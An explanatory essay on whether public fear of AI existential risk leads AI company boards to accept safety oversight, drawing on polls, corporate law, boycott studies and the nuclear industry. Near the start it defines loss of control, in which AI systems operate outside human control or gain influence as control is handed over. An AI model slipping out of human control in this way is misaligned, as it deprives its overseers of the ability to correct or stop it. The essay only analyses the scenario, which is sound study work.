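# Public Opinion on AI Existential Risk and Its Influence on Safety Oversight at AI Companies

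## The question and the steps between a worried public and a board decision

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised early versions of the concern, and pollsters now ask the public about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

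Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have meanwhile kept building stronger systems. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to spend a combined $650 billion while growing majorities were telling pollsters that they feared for jobs and education.

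Continued building does not prove that public worry has no effect. A company can go on training models and still test them for longer, hold one back, or give an outsider the right to stop it. The narrower question is whether public worry leads boards to accept safety oversight, meaning any arrangement by which someone other than the people building a model can examine, delay or stop it on safety grounds. For opinion to constrain a company's leaders in this way, four things must all happen:

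1. People are concerned about existential risk.
2. Someone able to hurt the company acts on that concern.
3. The company's leaders change a decision because of it.
4. The company fixes the change in a form that lasts.

If any step fails, public concern does not constrain company leaders. Hypothetically, if each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). Companies can therefore do largely as they please even when polls show overwhelming public concern.

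The people who can hurt a company are a much smaller group than the people who answer surveys. They are its customers, staff and investors, and the officials who can regulate or sue it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Reputational pressure is the loss a company expects because these groups think badly of it, and leaders who expect such a loss may respond before any of the groups acts.

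The causal claim in the third step is the hardest to establish. A company might accept oversight because its founders believe in it, it helps to recruit researchers, or a regulator insists on it. Each later part tests one or more of the four steps. Polls help show how real the concern is. Evidence about customers, investors, elections and law shows whether anyone penalizes companies for ignoring it, and the companies' decisions and promises show how they responded. Most of this evidence is American and dates from 2025 and 2026, so it may not apply in countries with other attitudes or other company law.

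### What counts as existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its potential. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. The second half of the definition includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair.

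Loss of control is the usual account of how AI could lead to such an outcome. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports deep disagreement among experts over whether human extinction is a plausible result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers control that people hand over passively, for instance as AI systems gradually gain economic and political influence. Loss of control is existential only if it is permanent, so a disaster that engineers ended after a year by shutting the system down would not count.

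Polls often blend this risk with three other worries.

Job loss is the most familiar worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, but a person can expect that without thinking about extinction.

Misuse is harder to separate from existential risk. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, and put malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, weapons) in a different category from loss of control. Bostrom defines existential risk by its outcome, so a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone would have caused an existential catastrophe, but a fraudster with a cloned voice would not. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents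 who fear for human survival may be thinking of quite different events.

General dislike of AI is broader still. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That question didn't specify a reason for concern, and answers differ greatly when questions name the harm. YouGov found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, but 41 percent were concerned that a technology of some kind would end the human race.

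These distinctions matter for boards because each worry has its own remedy. A company facing anger over jobs, for example, could pay for retraining without addressing who can stop a dangerous model.

### Samples and salience

One of the two main ways pollsters find respondents is probability sampling. They draw people at random from the population, by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, so they can estimate how far off the result may be by chance. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(d × 0.25 / n), where n is the number of respondents and d, the design effect, accounts for the precision lost in weighting the answers to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults about AI in the summer of 2026 with a design effect of 1.67, so the margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points either way.

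An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters weight their answers too, but weighting by age or region cannot correct for other ways volunteers differ from everyone else, or for careless or dishonest answers given to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on 29,937 interviews across three panels of each kind. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put absurd questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. About 7 percent answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare experiences. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, 1 to 2 percent of people on randomly recruited panels did the same.

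This kind of error distorts small percentages far more than large ones. Suppose that 7 percent of a sample pick the most alarming answer whatever the question. If 5 percent of the sincere respondents think extinction very likely, the poll result will be about 12 percent, more than double the true figure. If 73 percent of them are concerned, the result will be about 75 percent. A surprising minority figure from an opt-in panel therefore deserves more suspicion than a large majority. Probability samples also have weaknesses, and random sampling does not fix a badly worded question.

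Even an accurate poll may measure only what people think when someone asks them. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and it can be low even when the person's stated fear is extreme. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all respondents put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2 percent thought extinction was likely and also ranked AI that high. They were roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly a higher rate than among voters overall. People who expect extinction but vote, shop and invest on other grounds give company leaders little reason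 to change course.

### What a board does and what oversight can consist of

A board of directors is the small group legally responsible for directing a company. Delaware company law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, and Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places a company's business under the direction of its board unless its charter, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists the board's main tasks as setting and overseeing long-term plans and hiring, monitoring and firing the top executives. Management, led by the chief executive, runs the company from day to day. At an AI company, managers choose which model to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Delaware law does not require them to ask the board before releasing a product, so directors who want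 a say over dangerous models have to reserve that right.

Directors also have to find out about the danger. The statute protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, so a board can easily learn about a model mainly from the people who want to launch it.

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The rule should protect a board that delays a profitable model as well as one that releases it. But directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, so they must be able to defend a delay as good for both. They can cite public anger in that defense, since a launch that drives away customers or invites regulation hurts the business. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations,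 whose directors must also weigh a stated public mission and the interests of the people the company affects.

Some forms of safety oversight come closer than others to the power to stop a model, and a board committee can come closest. Delaware law lets a board give a committee of one or more directors nearly all its powers, though not the power to change the bylaws. The safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. An outside trust has less direct power. Anthropic's trust cannot block a model itself, but it can appoint a majority of the board and so replace the directors who could.

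A published safety framework is a policy stating which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and such measures remained largely voluntary. Without outside review, the company that wrote the framework also judges whether it has complied. An independent auditor can partly address this by checking the company's conduct against its policy. Auditors normally examine and report, so their findings change what a company does only if a board, a regulator or the public is ready to act on them.

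### Three tests of a board-level safety commitment

Any of these arrangements can be symbolic adoption, a policy or committee that a company takes on for appearance while it goes on deciding as before. A board-level safety commitment has to pass three tests:

- The board, or another body above the chief executive, adopts it.
- It names who may stop a project.
- Reversing it is costly.

A chief executive can withdraw anything that they or a predecessor granted. A promise to pause "if necessary" lets the people most eager to launch decide whether a pause is necessary. If a company can drop a promise without consequences, it will keep it only as long as people are watching.

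Suppose that after a month of bad headlines, an invented company called Alder issues a press release. It says that Alder will never launch a model it believes to be unsafe and is forming a safety council. The board has not voted, and the release gives no one the authority to stop anything. Alder could also cancel the promise with another press release, so it fails all three tests. The only consequence of backing out would be embarrassment, which depends on the same public attention that produced the promise.

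A second invented company, Birch, passes all three tests. It amends its charter to bar the release of any model above a listed danger threshold without written approval from a committee of three directors who have no job or shares in the company. Changing the clause requires the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, Birch's board must first pass a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, a majority of the outstanding stock must then approve it, and the company must file it with the state. Open Casebook, a law teaching text, explains that either the board or a majority of stockholders can therefore block an amendment. Repealing the clause, or the two-thirds requirement itself, would take the same procedure with a two-thirds stockholder vote.

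If Birch's directors had only passed a resolution, they would have met the first test and perhaps the second, but not the third. A board of seven normally needs four directors for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present, so three directors could undo the promise at the next meeting.

The charter clause also has weak points. The board picks the committee's members, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove directors without giving a reason, so Birch's owners could fill the committee with more compliant people without changing the clause. How hard the clause is to repeal also depends on who holds the votes. A founder with 40 percent of the votes could not repeal it alone, but one with 70 percent could install a willing board and then repeal the clause.

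## Three views of how far public opinion binds AI companies

Few real companies would bind themselves as the fictional Birch did without expecting something in return. Public worry might give them a reason, but people who study companies or campaign against them disagree about how strong a reason it is. Some think a company's need for a good reputation forces it to respond to public fear. Others think companies can wait for public anger to pass, or even profit from it. A third group argues that public opinion binds companies only once it becomes law.

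Most of the research behind these views concerns American boycotts, environmental campaigns and industrial accidents from before the AI boom. Its explanations of how pressure works may apply to AI companies better than its numerical estimates do.

### Reputation as a constraint

If the customers, staff, investors and officials a company depends on come to fear AI, looking reckless hurts the company more, even if no law has changed. Roser similarly concludes from American polls that the industry will have to take public concern much more seriously if it wants people's trust.

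The economist David Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, traced the influence of activists to the possibility that the public will support their cause. On this theory, polls can matter even when customers take no action.

Baron uses the term "private politics" for campaigns that target companies directly instead of going through legislatures, agencies or courts. Activists often choose this route because their opponents can easily block a bill. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) quotes Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network, who found companies "more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were".

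Baron and Diermeier model a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. A company open to pressure gives in if

profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from carrying on − harm.

The company will therefore accept any demand that costs it no more than the reward and the harm combined. The harm can be lost sales, trouble recruiting on campuses, unwelcome attention from politicians or a higher cost of raising capital. An AI company that competes for scarce researchers and needs huge sums for computing is vulnerable to all of these.

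Activists can pressure a company that the public doesn't know by targeting its customers, as the Rainforest Action Network did in its campaign against logging in old-growth forests. Few shoppers had heard of the timber company Boise Cascade, so the group went after businesses that bought its wood and had brands to protect. The copy-shop chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying old-growth products, and the home improvement chain Home Depot agreed to phase them out. Its competitor Lowe's gave in before the group had run any advertisements against it. Faced with losing these buyers, Boise Cascade then agreed to stop logging old growth. Campaigners against an AI company could similarly pressure the banks that finance it or the well-known brands that use its models.

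A company that gives in also then has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. When Citigroup accepted the network's demands on lending to environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase and urge them to follow. By the same logic, the first AI company to accept outside oversight would have a reason to press the others to accept it too.

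#### What boycotts do to companies

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, examined how often such threats succeed and why some boycott targets concede while others do not. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary from his university saying that 53 of the 144 companies in the sample, or 37 percent, conceded. Media attention made a concession more likely, while an earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. Companies whose reputations were already suffering were the most willing to concede. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a lower success rate of about 25 percent.

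King (2011) then looked at share prices in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, using 133 American boycotts that began between 1990 and 2005 and received at least one report in a national newspaper. The boycotts had 189 corporate targets, 177 of which had usable data. For each target, he used the previous 239 days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far they departed from that pattern on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after. According to the Kellogg School, the shares fell by an average of half a percent at the announcement and by 0.7 percent for each later day of national coverage.

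The announcement effect is uncertain. King's table gives an average fall of 0.43 percent with a standard deviation of 3.62, so results varied widely between companies. With 177 companies, these figures are compatible with a true average anywhere between a fall of about 1 percent and a rise of 0.1 percent. Repeated coverage seems to do more damage than the announcement, but the average target attracted only 0.59 further newspaper articles. AI companies in 2026 received far more coverage than that, although general alarm about an industry differs from a campaign that makes one demand of one company.

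King's sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list theirs in September 2026, so they had no daily share price for a protest to affect. But the planned offerings may make their leaders more sensitive to bad publicity for a while.

A company that angers the public can also lose the goodwill of officials, even if the law doesn't change. In *Blacklisted Businesses* (2016), McDonnell and Werner found that after a company was boycotted, politicians refunded a larger share of its campaign contributions, and it received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.

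Baron reached a similar conclusion from a broader study with two co-authors, using data on 2,010 companies from 1996 to 2004. "Social pressure matters," he said in Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance*.

Public pressure on AI companies may work well when people demand changes in visible conduct, but poorly when they demand changes in how power is divided inside the company. A customer can check whether a shop still sells old-growth timber, but almost no one outside an AI company can check whether its safety committee is free to stop a launch.

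### Outlasting or steering opinion

Skeptics can point to how little shoppers punish companies for poor conduct. The accounting professor Danye Wang and two co-authors studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020 to see how shoppers responded to news reports of poor conduct on environmental, social or governance issues. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that stores often lost less than one visit each per day, and that visits had almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many places, new customers replaced those who stayed away. Wang suggested that a company's best response may be to wait for the protest to end.

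She allowed for exceptions. Target scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups and then lost shoppers who objected to the retreat. An AI company that slowed down would probably face less of this kind of backlash, because few Americans are enthusiastic about AI. Competitors would be a bigger concern. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that concedes earns less than an otherwise identical rival that does not. In frontier AI, a model may lead the field for only a few months, so a delay can use up much of the time when it would have earned the most.

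Even King is unsure how long protest will stay effective. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), he said that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, and that targets might do better to "wait it out" now that so many controversies compete for attention. Companies may find fear of extinction especially easy to wait out, since few of the voters in Jain's survey who expected extinction also ranked AI among their top issues.

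The theory of private politics also gives companies a reason to resist pressure. Baron and Diermeier found that activists demand more and threaten greater harm when a company is more likely to yield. In the simplest version of their model, the threatened harm is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the company yields. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threat becomes four times as large. Companies with better practices also face higher demands. A board could reasonably fear that making one safety concession will lead activists to demand another.

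#### Looking responsible

Companies can also try to change what people think of them. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size, reputation and past publicity. It counted their press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and after each boycott began. The average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37 for boycotted companies and fell from 2.61 to about 2.4 for the comparison group. None of the releases issued after a boycott mentioned it. Companies responded to criticism by publicizing their good works instead, and they did so more when the boycott received more coverage. Press releases don't show what a company did about the complaint, so some may also have conceded.

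The theory of symbolic adoption explains how a company could do something similar with safety oversight. It goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an article in which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that society comes to expect certain offices and procedures of any respectable organization. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures get in the way, the organization keeps them on paper, lets people work as before, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

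Applied to AI, the theory predicts that public fear will produce more safety councils, frameworks and reports, but little change to launch dates. One test is whether a safety body has ever delayed a launch against management's wishes. If none has, the theory could still be wrong, because managers may avoid proposing launches they expect the body to refuse. Another test is whether outsiders may inspect the body's records, since decoupling depends on a lack of outside inspection.

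Symbolic rules are sometimes enforced later. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American elementary school whose teachers had long treated accountability rules as a formality. A new principal enforced them, and the school went through years of turmoil. A safety policy that a company adopts for show could likewise start to constrain it if a later director, regulator or judge insists on it.

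#### Warnings as publicity

AI companies can also steer opinion by voicing the fear themselves. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their most advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Both companies were seeking capital ahead of their stock market listings, and the midterm elections were approaching.

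The critics in the story had different complaints. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk was "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", including the military use of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

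Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), he argued that the largest companies can hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors, chipmakers and cloud providers. He expected them to keep competitors out of the industry, "using the safety as the reason".

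If Shoker is right, companies may respond to public fear of extinction without addressing surveillance and weapons. Rolfes's argument implies that a company that wants to keep out small competitors should favor rules with high fixed costs for everyone, since a $50 million testing bill could bankrupt a start-up but barely affect a large company. Company support for rules that bind only the largest developers would be evidence against his explanation.

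The companies respond that they are saying what they believe. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, its position predates the planned listing. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI noted that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a greater sacrifice than making a speech.

There is also older evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People with no product to promote have issued similar warnings, and some have given up jobs to do so. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause in development.

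Evidence that executives believe their own warnings does not refute Rolfes, because a sincere warning can still be good publicity, and a profit motive does not show that a warning is false. Whether public opinion constrains AI companies depends more on the effect of the warnings than on the motive behind them. A chief executive who says that a technology could endanger humanity gives critics a quotation to use at every later launch, and makes it more damaging for the company to be caught with weak safeguards. The same statement may also reassure investors and officials that the company is one of the careful ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone checks the company's safeguards.

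### An industry that shares one reputation

People who favor regulation can accept that public fear hurts companies, but they worry that it hurts careful companies as well as careless ones. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, argued in *Supercapitalism* (2007) that competition leaves companies little room to sacrifice profit for the public good, so citizens who want companies to act differently have to change the rules for all of them. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, made a similar argument about AI in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and calling for regulation.

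The theory behind this position is that outsiders often cannot tell a safe company from an unsafe one, so an accident at one AI company may turn people against all of them. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002), in *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem*, compared an industry's reputation to a common pasture. Each herder keeps the whole gain from grazing another animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so the herders together ruin it. Similarly, a company that cuts corners on safety keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

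The problem is worse if the public judges an industry by its least careful member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good in this way. If one of five AI companies is careless, extra caution at the other four does little to improve their shared reputation.

Companies can respond by making their differences visible, for example by publishing independent test results, so that each earns its own reputation. They can also agree on common standards and police one another. The American chemical industry tried common standards after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that the industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care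 program in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members hoped to improve that image by voluntarily addressing environmental and safety concerns.

Lenox and Andrew King (not Brayden King, who studied boycotts) had already examined the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. Because the program had no explicit penalties, a poor performer could join, benefit from the shared reputation and leave the work to others.

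### A worked example: three months of delay

Suppose a company called Cedar has finished a model, and its directors are considering three more months of safety tests. The company and all the figures here are invented.

- The delay would cost Cedar $450 million in profit.
- The tests would reduce the chance of an accident that sets off a strong public reaction from 4 percent to 1 percent.
- The reaction would cost $20 billion through lost customers, more expensive capital and new restrictions.

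If Cedar bears the whole loss, the tests save it an expected 0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million. That is more than $450 million, so Cedar should delay.

Now suppose the public cannot tell five AI companies apart, and the $20 billion loss falls equally on all of them. Cedar's share is $4 billion and its expected saving from the tests is 0.03 × $4 billion = $120 million, so it should launch. The tests are still worth $600 million to the five companies together, but $480 million of that goes to Cedar's rivals. Even tests that removed the risk completely would save Cedar only $160 million.

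If the other four companies face the same choice, Cedar's position depends on what they do:

| Who delays | Cedar's share of the damage avoided | Cost of Cedar's own delay | Cedar's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cedar alone | $120 million | $450 million | −$330 million |
| All five | $600 million | $450 million | $150 million |
| The other four | $480 million | $0 | $480 million |

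Cedar is $330 million better off launching, whatever the others do. The other companies reason the same way, so all five launch, although each would gain $150 million if all five delayed. A law requiring the tests would solve the problem, and it would probably make the delay cheaper too, because no company would lose customers to a rival while it waited.

The result in this example depends equally on how the public assigns blame and how strongly it reacts. If people blame only the company that had the accident, and Cedar would lose the full $20 billion whatever happened to its competitors, Cedar should delay even without a law. If customers return within weeks and the total loss is only $5 billion, the tests save $150 million even when Cedar bears all of it, and the directors should launch. In that case, the skeptics would be right even if the companies did not share a reputation.

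Whether the directors decide to launch can also depend on the information they have. A manager who thinks the tests would cut the risk by two percentage points instead of three will estimate the saving at $400 million and recommend launching even if Cedar bears the whole loss. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that manager wrong.

However the public assigns blame, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so concern for its finances gives it no more reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent its own bankruptcy. Reputational pressure can make leaders respond to warnings and smaller accidents, but it cannot penalize them in proportion to the harm of extinction.

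### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is a useful test because its companies managed to police one another. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident affected every company with a nuclear plant. Protesters marched on Washington, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licenses for most of a year.

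The utilities responded that December by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the other utilities, so a badly run plant embarrasses its leaders in front of their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each company's future depended on how the worst company behaved.

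Safety improved on several measures. By the industry's count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. New regulations and better equipment contributed, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the institute. But the utilities created it without a statute ordering them to, which counts against the strict claim that public opinion binds companies only through law.

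Yet the institute relied on the government's power to close a plant, and its peer pressure had much more effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the regulator acted. The institute's inspectors had criticized the plant for years without much result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then attacked the owner's recovery plans, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

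Federal law also gave the utilities a financial stake in one another's safety. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, can require all reactor operators to contribute when damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. An accident elsewhere could therefore cost a utility money as well as reduce public trust in it.

AI companies would find this model harder to copy. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could pass safety costs on to customers, close a plant for repairs without losing business to a competitor, and share technical lessons freely. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The utilities also acted after a real accident, whereas most public fear about AI and human survival concerns something that has not happened. The nuclear case suggests that a shared reputation can produce serious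 oversight when a regulator backs that oversight and competition is weak. Frontier AI companies face strong competition, and the United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers.

### Where the views part

The three views differ in how they treat the depth of public concern. Reputation can constrain a company only if enough people would act on their fear, or if its leaders believe they would. Skeptics expect concern to fade as news coverage declines. People who expect public opinion to work through law can rely on shallower concern, as long as it is strong enough to influence legislators at the right moment.

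If public fear constrains AI companies, those with worse safety records should find it harder to keep customers, hire researchers or raise money. The skeptics expect no such penalty, and Rolfes expects the companies that warn most loudly to attract capital. If both careful and careless companies were penalized, that would support the theory of a reputation commons.

Baron's theory treats pressure on companies as an alternative to legislation, which opponents can block. Reich, Toner and McCauley think pressure must lead to legislation. The nuclear case has elements of both views, since the utilities did more than the law required but a regulator could close their plants. Companies may also accept oversight to head off a stricter law, in which case the threat of legislation matters even if no bill passes.

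Baron and Diermeier's model treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs profit against harm. In a real company, founders, managers, staff and directors may want different things. Public pressure could therefore persuade most of the board and still change nothing if the person who decides whether to launch a product disagrees.

The skeptics expect companies' promises to weaken once public attention moves on. According to the theory of symbolic adoption, an oversight committee may remain after it has lost its influence. Laws usually last longer than promises, although legislators can repeal them and regulators can stop enforcing them.

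## How many people fear an AI catastrophe, and how wording changes the number

In April 2023, one pollster found that 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Another found that 4 percent thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. The pollsters had asked different questions, and public opinion had no time to change between the two polls.

Which question pollsters ask also matters for companies, because people are more likely to act on a fear they bring up themselves and still hold a year later.

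### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned, and 11 percent not concerned at all. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, so the result is unlikely to come from the careless volunteers who distort opt-in panels.

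The wording, however, makes it easy to express concern. A technology can potentially threaten survival without being likely to end it, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned. Roser takes the result to mean that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk. The answers support that reading, but not the stronger claim that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

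Only 33 percent of all adults in the poll feared autonomous agents more than human misuse, so rogue AI was the greater worry for fewer than half of the 73 percent.

Two weeks earlier, on September 13–15, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought this "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. News reports rounded the 63 percent total to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That headline overstates the answers, since a person can rate a risk as moderate without being terrified of it.

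The "almost certain" group is the least reliable part of this result. Online polls of this kind usually draw on opt-in panels. If 7 percent of the sample had picked the most alarming answer regardless of the question, the figure among sincere respondents would be about 11 percent. The published margin of error of 2.2 points matches the standard formula for a simple random sample of this size, so it does not seem to account for weighting.

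CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The poll's question comes closer to measuring fear of losing control of AI than Quinnipiac's does, but it doesn't measure fear of extinction, because an AI system could harm people without endangering humanity as a whole.

All three polls followed a burst of alarming news, including an Anthropic engineer's public resignation. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Some respondents may therefore have been repeating a warning they had just heard from people they considered well informed. Polls from a single month cannot show how many would have given the same answer when there was less alarming news.

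### What people mean by "concerned"

YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In its poll of March 31 to April 2, 2026, 18 percent of 1,099 adult citizens were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2026). The total of 45 percent is 28 points below Quinnipiac's figure.

Part of the gap comes from the answer choices. YouGov let respondents choose "not sure", and 18 percent did. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, since people polled by telephone usually have to volunteer that they don't know. Among those who gave an opinion, 54 percent were concerned in the YouGov poll and 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, which shrinks the gap to 20 points.

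Differences in wording, sampling and timing could explain the rest of the gap. "Threaten human survival" is milder than "cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also reached people by random dialing and polled six months later, after the September warnings. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to growing fear.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies public attitudes to such risks, pointed out in 2023 that respondents might use it to report at least three things: how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost anyone would call human extinction very bad, so a person using the second meaning could say "very concerned" while thinking extinction almost impossible.

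To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, a website where volunteers take paid surveys, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to match the US population. It estimated that 72 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with believing it would cause extinction.

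The share of adults who worried about AI at least a fair amount in their daily lives rose from 28 percent in April 2023 to about 44 percent in early 2025, when Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults. In the 2025 survey, 37 percent worried only a little bit and 19 percent not at all. But the question covers every effect of AI on people's lives and on society, so the increase could come entirely from fears about work or schools.

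### Putting a probability on extinction

Questions about the likelihood of extinction are less ambiguous, but the answers depend on the deadline. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. YouGov set no deadline in a poll earlier that month, so respondents could include extinction centuries from now, and 44 percent thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely.

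In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent and the median was 15 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would answer exactly zero.

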